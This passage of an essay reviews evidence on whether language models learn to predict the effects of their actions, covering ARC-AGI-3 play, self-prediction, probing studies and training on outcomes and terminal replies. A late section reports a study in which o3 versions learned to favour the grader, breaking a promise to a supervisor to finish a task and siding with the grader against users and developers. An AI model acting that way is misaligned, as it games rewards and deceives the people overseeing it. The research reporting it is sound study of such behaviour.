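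The two set-ups differ in what the model retains between moves. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the same two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Much of the early failure therefore seems to have come from losing track of what had happened, rather than from an inability to learn the rules. The model's weights stay fixed during a game, so it must be learning from the record of its own actions and their results.

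### A transition model or good search?

A system might win an unfamiliar game by trying many moves. Planning with a transition model is also a kind of search, so the important question is whether the system searches in the game itself or in a model of it.

Suppose a game has four buttons and only one sequence of six presses solves a level. A player who tried the 4⁶ (4,096) possible sequences in the game would usually need thousands of presses. If each button always has the same effect, another player could press each one once to see what it does, work out the right sequence in her head and then play it, using only ten presses in total. The scoring in ARC-AGI-3 penalises the first player heavily because it counts actions, not computation.

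Efficient play is therefore good evidence of a transition model. On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A model that searched by trying actions in the game could hardly have used so few, unless the games closely resembled ones it already knew. Richens and colleagues' theorem also suggests that an agent that can reach many varied goals must have learned what its actions do.

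What the model wrote provides more direct evidence. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules for how they interact and the exact order of planned actions. In a separate set-up where it could run code, Astra wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added combat rules and a model of the guards' patrols. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what it observed. This is very close to what Sutton asks of a transition model, except that the corrections went into program files rather than the network's weights.

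Zeng and colleagues built a system, Schema, that requires this procedure. It has a language model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against the history of play and use the program to plan its moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it, using the same weights. The second figure is slightly inflated because the researchers reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Still, the comparison shows that a model's score without such a procedure can greatly understate what it can predict when it has to write down its predictions and check them.

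Researchers can also read a written transition model without the probe they would need for one in a network's activations. They can run the program from a state that never occurred in the game, choose an action the agent never took and check whether the result is right.

But the games suit this method unusually well. ARC Prize points out that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. In such a game, one failed prediction proves that a rule is wrong or incomplete. A robot with worn tyres can't learn as much from a single wheelspin, which is compatible with many levels of grip. A player can also restart a game after a failed experiment, whereas an agent that deletes a customer's records to find out what a command does can't undo the damage by starting again.

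The AI critic Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he took Astra's notes as vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the ability is, and complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. That complaint is fair for the ARC-AGI-3 results generally. The highest scores come from the set-up that preserves Astra's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see. Researchers can inspect the moves, notes and programs, but have not published probes of the activations that produced them.

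### Predicting their own behaviour

An agent that plans several steps ahead also has to predict its own later actions, because they partly determine the results of its first action. For example, deleting a file before installing a new version is safe only if the agent will finish the installation.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can learn to predict themselves. They asked a model to predict a property of its answer to a hypothetical prompt, such as the second character, and compared the prediction with the answer it gave when actually prompted. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first model's answers, using records of the first model's behavior. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the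 time.

Llama apparently had access to something about itself that its recorded behaviour didn't reveal to GPT-4o. It can't have learned this by imitating people's descriptions of Llama, so the result is a problem for a strict version of claim (a). But a fairly modest explanation is that the same network answers both the hypothetical question and the real prompt, so it may partly compute the answer to the prompt and then report the second character. It could then predict its own output without knowing what that output will cause. The method also worked only for simple tasks, and failed when the model had to predict features of longer outputs such as stories.

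Predicting success is more useful to an agent, and it requires knowledge of the task as well as of itself. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Some models lowered their estimates after the researchers showed them their earlier failures, but others did not. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes agents that succeeded 22% of the time but predicted success 77% of the time.

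Such an error can make a sensible decision rule harmful. Suppose an agent gains one point for completing a job and loses one for failing at it. If its chance of success is 77%, accepting the job gains it 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 points on average, but if the chance is 22%, accepting loses it 0.56. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the poor decisions came mainly from the estimates.

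Newer models may do better, but forecasting elections well evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can forecast its own work, for which it has no market prices to use and few human descriptions to copy. These two studies of success, like the contests, rely on models' outputs and actions.

### Inside a model that writes robot programs

The best-known internal evidence about future states comes from a small network. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid with commands such as "move" and "turn left". Before each program, the training text showed examples of the grid at the start and end, but never the states in between. The network learned only to predict the next token, and by the end of training it wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new examples.

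Jin and Rinard stopped the network at different points while it was writing a program and fitted probes to its activations. The probes recovered features of the robot's state at that point, such as which way it was facing. To some extent, they also recovered states the robot would reach after commands the network had not yet written. As the network was trained, the probes' accuracy rose along with the network's ability to write correct programs.

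Jin and Rinard tested whether the activations might contain only a list of the commands so far, from which the probe learned to work out the robot's state. They exchanged the meanings of some commands, so that "turn left" meant "turn right", for example, and calculated the states that the same programs would produce under the new meanings. They then trained new probes to recover these states from the same activations. A probe that worked out the states from a list of commands should do as well with the new meanings as with the old ones, but the new probes did considerably worse. So the network must already have partly interpreted the commands according to their real meanings.

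This control is stronger than a comparison with random labels, because the false states follow rules as orderly as the true ones. It deals with the worry that the probe learns the task itself. But it doesn't show that the network uses the states, because Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands and not the network's activations.

The result for future states also needs careful interpretation, because the network could see the grid on which the program had to end and was generating the commands itself. A probe that recovers the robot's next position may therefore have found a plan to go there. A transition model must also give the results of commands the network doesn't output. If the robot is facing a wall, for example, the network should represent that "move" would fail even when it is about to write "turn left". Probes fitted only to the path the robot takes can't test this.

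Even so, the experiment goes further than the ones on Othello and chess, whose probes recovered the current board and the latest change to it. It also shows that a network can learn intermediate effects of actions from text that contains only the beginning and the end. However, somebody had to run the programs to produce the end states in that text. Claim (b), that nothing checks a language model's predictions against what follows an action, remains true of this network, because it did not learn by running programs and observing the results.

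Researchers who probe larger agents, as Okcu and colleagues did with the grid game, have mostly looked for representations of the present state. To find a transition model inside an agent, a researcher would have to stop it before it acts and try to decode its predictions for several possible actions, including ones it is about to reject. She would then change one of those predictions and check whether the agent chose differently.

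This experiment can be done on open models. But the strongest evidence that language models can predict the effects of their actions comes from closed models such as Astra, whose activations only their developers can examine. For these models, the evidence of a transition model consists of efficient play, written notes and working programs.

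## Does training on outcomes supply the missing ground truth?

The language models that now play unfamiliar games and repair software have usually had more training after pretraining, including a stage in which a computer checks their attempts at tasks. Developers call this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen team explains how it works and describes Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion weights.

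Given a competitive programming problem, the model writes eight attempts, each with its reasoning and a program. Another computer runs the programs on tests. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its program passes every test within the time and memory limits, and −1 if it doesn't. (For mathematics problems, a checker compares the model's final answer with the known one.) The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is (2 − 6) / 8 = −0.5, so each success counts as 1.5 and each failure as −0.5, leaving aside a correction for length. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed ones less probable. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the algorithm skips the group.

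Training on outcomes largely answers claim (c), that a language model has no goal and so no output is the right one. A program that passes the tests is right even if nobody has written one like it. This training also meets Sutton's own standard, that the right action is the one that brings reward.

Training on outcomes only partly answers claim (b), that nothing checks a language model's predictions against what follows an action. The tests check the consequences of an attempt, but the model doesn't have to predict those consequences. It could learn by trial and error to write working programs without getting any better at predicting what a program will do. Judging claim (a), that a language model models speakers and not the world they speak about, requires other evidence, because a reward doesn't show what the model represents.

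### Learning what the environment did

A programming agent types a command into a terminal, reads the reply and types another command. Suppose it runs a script, gets a message that a file is missing and eventually fails at its task. The reward indicates only that the whole attempt failed, while the message shows how the computer responded to one command.

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual algorithm makes little use of such messages, because it applies a loss only to the agent's own tokens. The agent can react to the missing file, but training doesn't penalise it for having expected the script to run. In one of the paper's set-ups, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded. At a success rate of 15%, learning whether an attempt succeeded gives only about 0.61 bits of information, while the terminal's replies may run to many pages.

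ECHO trains the model on the replies as well:

total loss = outcome loss + 0.05 × reply loss

The reply loss is the pretraining loss, −log p, averaged over the tokens that the terminal printed. It is the check that is missing according to claim (b), and it closely resembles the second loss that Ortega and colleagues proposed. If the model that prescribed drug A without testing its patients were trained this way on its own cases, half of the patients in its training data would recover, and it would stop predicting 90%.

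Shrivastava and colleagues then tested how well their models predicted the terminal's replies to another model's commands. ECHO reduced Qwen3-8B's loss per token from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25 on two less familiar sets of tasks. Training on outcomes alone barely changed these losses, although it raised the share of familiar tasks that the model solved from 34.2% to 54.9%. So a model can become much better at solving tasks without becoming better at predicting what commands will do. This fits Sutton's remark to Patel that a transition model is "not learned from reward". But the model already predicted the replies fairly well before either kind of training. If the researchers used natural logarithms, a loss of 0.29 corresponds to a typical probability of about 75% for the correct token, so pretraining must have supplied a good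 deal of this knowledge.

Before reinforcement learning, Meta had trained Code World Model to predict consequences, using two sets of records. One set showed the values of a Python program's variables after each line. If a function sets y to 1 and then adds y × i to y for i = 0, 1 and 2, the model has to predict that y becomes 1, then 2, then 6. The other set contained three million records of software agents at work, including failed attempts. Meta trained the model to predict the agents' commands and about half of the computer's replies.

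Meta measured the effect of these records on smaller models with eight billion weights. Adding the Python records raised their accuracy at predicting a function's output from 44.6% to 73.9%, but hardly changed the share of real software problems they fixed (18.6% without the records, 18.4% with them). Adding the agents' records raised that share to 22.1%, though the gain may have come partly from imitating the agents' commands. Other language models had chosen those commands, so at this stage Code World Model was still learning from the consequences of their actions rather than its own.

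In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the model try its own actions. They start with an expert's record of a task, such as booking a flight. At each step, the model proposes several actions that the expert didn't take, and the system carries them out and records what happens. An invalid date, for instance, might produce an error message. The model first learns to predict these results, then to imitate the expert. The results provide evidence of what happens when someone makes a different choice, which the doctors' records lacked, and nobody has to score them. In eight environments, the method worked better than imitation alone and gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point.

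Later designs vary what the model has to predict. *EnvRL* (2026) also trains the model to infer which action caused a change, and *Model What Matters* (2026) focuses on the parts of the environment's responses that matter to later decisions.

### Does better prediction lead to better action?

ECHO raised success rates on TerminalBench-2.0, a difficult test of work in a terminal, compared with training on outcomes alone. Qwen3-8B solved 5.17% of the tasks instead of 2.70%, and the larger Qwen3-14B solved 10.79% instead of 5.17%. A third model, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, improved only from 7.64% to 7.87%.

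The models may have acted better because they had learned how terminals behave. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this kind of explanation with a text game about household tasks. They rewarded a model when its prediction of the next observation resembled the true one. For comparison, they trained a second copy to predict observations taken from unrelated moments in the game, and a third copy with rewards decided by a coin toss.

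| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Random rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

These results come from a version of the game that lists the permitted actions. The model trained on mismatched observations became much worse at predicting what would happen, but kept most of the improvement in solving tasks. In a version without the list, it solved 14.52% of tasks in one attempt, compared with 8.95% for the model trained on true observations. All the trained models considered more alternatives before acting and got stuck in loops less often, which probably explains some of the improvement.

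ECHO's results on prediction are not in doubt, because the researchers measured prediction directly. They also compared ECHO with models that had the same outcome training, which should control for some of the side effects that Che and colleagues found. But to show that better prediction caused the better performance, they would need to repeat the training with the terminal's replies shuffled among the commands.

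Training on prediction can also make a model worse at its task. An agent that only has to predict the results of its actions can do well by choosing actions that do very little. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave the reply loss four times its usual weight, some models ended up issuing commands whose results were easy to predict but no longer useful.

### Probes before and after training

Probes could show whether training on outcomes changes what a model represents. A researcher could fit probes to a single model before reinforcement learning, after training on outcomes alone, and after training on both outcomes and replies. The probes would test for a fact about the computer that isn't visible on the screen, such as whether a certain file exists. She could then edit the representation and see whether the agent's next command changed. This would connect the evidence from probes directly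 to Sutton's critique, but few studies come close to doing it. Shrivastava and colleagues had suitable models from before and after training, but they report only the models' outputs.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares four models before and after reinforcement learning. The training left their activations almost identical, and the AUROC of a probe fitted beforehand changed by at most 0.002. However, the probe concerned the safety of prompts, not a world state. The researchers left these models out of their main analysis because a model that has barely changed can't show whether a probe still works after a larger change.

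Two other papers cover parts of the missing experiment. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses probes to test whether models represent which actions are allowed and what will be true after an action, but those models learned from example plans rather than outcomes. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) examines how explicitly training a model to predict states affects later reinforcement learning.

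*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether rewards alone produce a state representation. It studies networks far smaller than language models, trained on simple tasks with a hidden state.

In one task, a network receives a string of 0s and 1s, chooses about half of the symbols itself and earns a reward if the final number of 1s is even. To do well, it must track whether the count so far is odd or even, which isn't given in the input. With a weak training algorithm, the networks did no better than random play and probes found no trace of the count. With a stronger algorithm, both the networks' play and the probe results improved, but only partly.

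Allchin also tested 103 tasks in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so a network needs to keep track of the state. The probe failed to recover the state well enough in 86 of them. Most of these networks also earned little reward, and high reward without a recoverable state was rare. On a task that required counting in fives, the probe beat guessing by 14 percentage points when the network learned only from reward. The margin rose to 38 points when an extra symbol revealed the state a tenth of the time, and to 47 when the network also had to predict that symbol. In these experiments, informative observations improved the probe's accuracy more than the prediction loss did. The networks had no pretraining, though, so the results don't show what rewards add to a language model that may already represent the state.

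The closest finding in a large language model concerns the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. Linear probes could distinguish between training environments that were easier or harder to cheat in, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic steered the activations away from the representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

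### Learning the checker

Højmark and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can learn to produce what its grader rewards in much the same way as a pretrained model learns to predict speakers. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

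With the late version of o3, the copy trained to believe that the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed comparatively little change. The increase was small and the evidence mixed on two of the four main tests. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found none adequate.

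As with speakers, the proxy and the real target usually agree. Most people are right about where a city is, and most programs that pass their tests work. More examples where they agree can't show whether a model has learned to follow the proxy or the target, just as they couldn't separate the direct translator from the human simulator.

But a speaker model matches what someone would write, whereas the late version of o3 chose actions that it expected a grader to reward. The experiment also doesn't show that o3 failed to represent the task or its developers' wishes. In one example, o3 recalled in its written reasoning that the leaders wanted honesty, and it broke its promise anyway. The results are therefore better evidence about what guides the model's actions than about what it represents.

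They are also a problem for Sutton's account of claim (c). If the right action is the one that brings reward, the copy that broke its promise to satisfy the grader did the right thing. Its developers would disagree, because they meant the reward as a stand-in for what they wanted. Training on outcomes provides ground truth about whether an attempt passes a check, which is only as good a guide to the world as the check is. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so it is an excellent guide to whether a proof is valid. But a faulty program may pass a short set of tests, and a human rater may accept the myth about goldfish.

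### Sutton's answers

Sutton would still object even if the check were perfect, because he treats mathematics as a special case. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said that in mathematics "we know what the operators are", and that Lean determines how each step changes the state of a proof. The system has to find a good sequence of steps, but not discover what each step does. The machine-checked proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are therefore strong evidence of what a model can do when the rules are known, but not of whether it can learn how an unfamiliar world responds.

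Sutton also said that the field had no examples of a system learning a model and then planning with it, though he expected that someone might find a counterexample. GPT-6 Astra's programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games look like one, but the games were small and deterministic.

Javed's other answer is that people build the environments. Meta's team prepared more than 35,000 software environments for Code World Model, removed tasks that were too easy and added hints to some that were too hard. When the interviewers mentioned self-driving cars trained in simulation, he replied that engineers have to notice where the simulation differs from the road and correct it. He thinks agents should learn from simulators that they make themselves and can correct from experience.

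This objection is weaker against ECHO, because a terminal actually runs the agent's commands. People still chose the tasks and wrote the tests, but Shrivastava and colleagues also tried training without the tests. They trained a model that had already been through ECHO for another 100 steps, using only the loss on the terminal's replies, so the model got no signal about whether it had succeeded. At best, its success rate rose by 3.8 percentage points on familiar tasks. For three unfamiliar sets of tasks, the researchers first had to discard attempts that contained malformed commands. The best results there were gains of 10.0 points on writing Python scripts and 5.2 on a second set, and a loss of 3.9 on the third.

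An agent can therefore sometimes improve just by predicting what its actions will do and seeing what happens, which is close to what Sutton wants. Because this needs no grader, it could in principle continue after release, when developers normally freeze a model's weights. But the experiment was short, took place in environments that people had prepared, and began with a model that had already learned from rewards.
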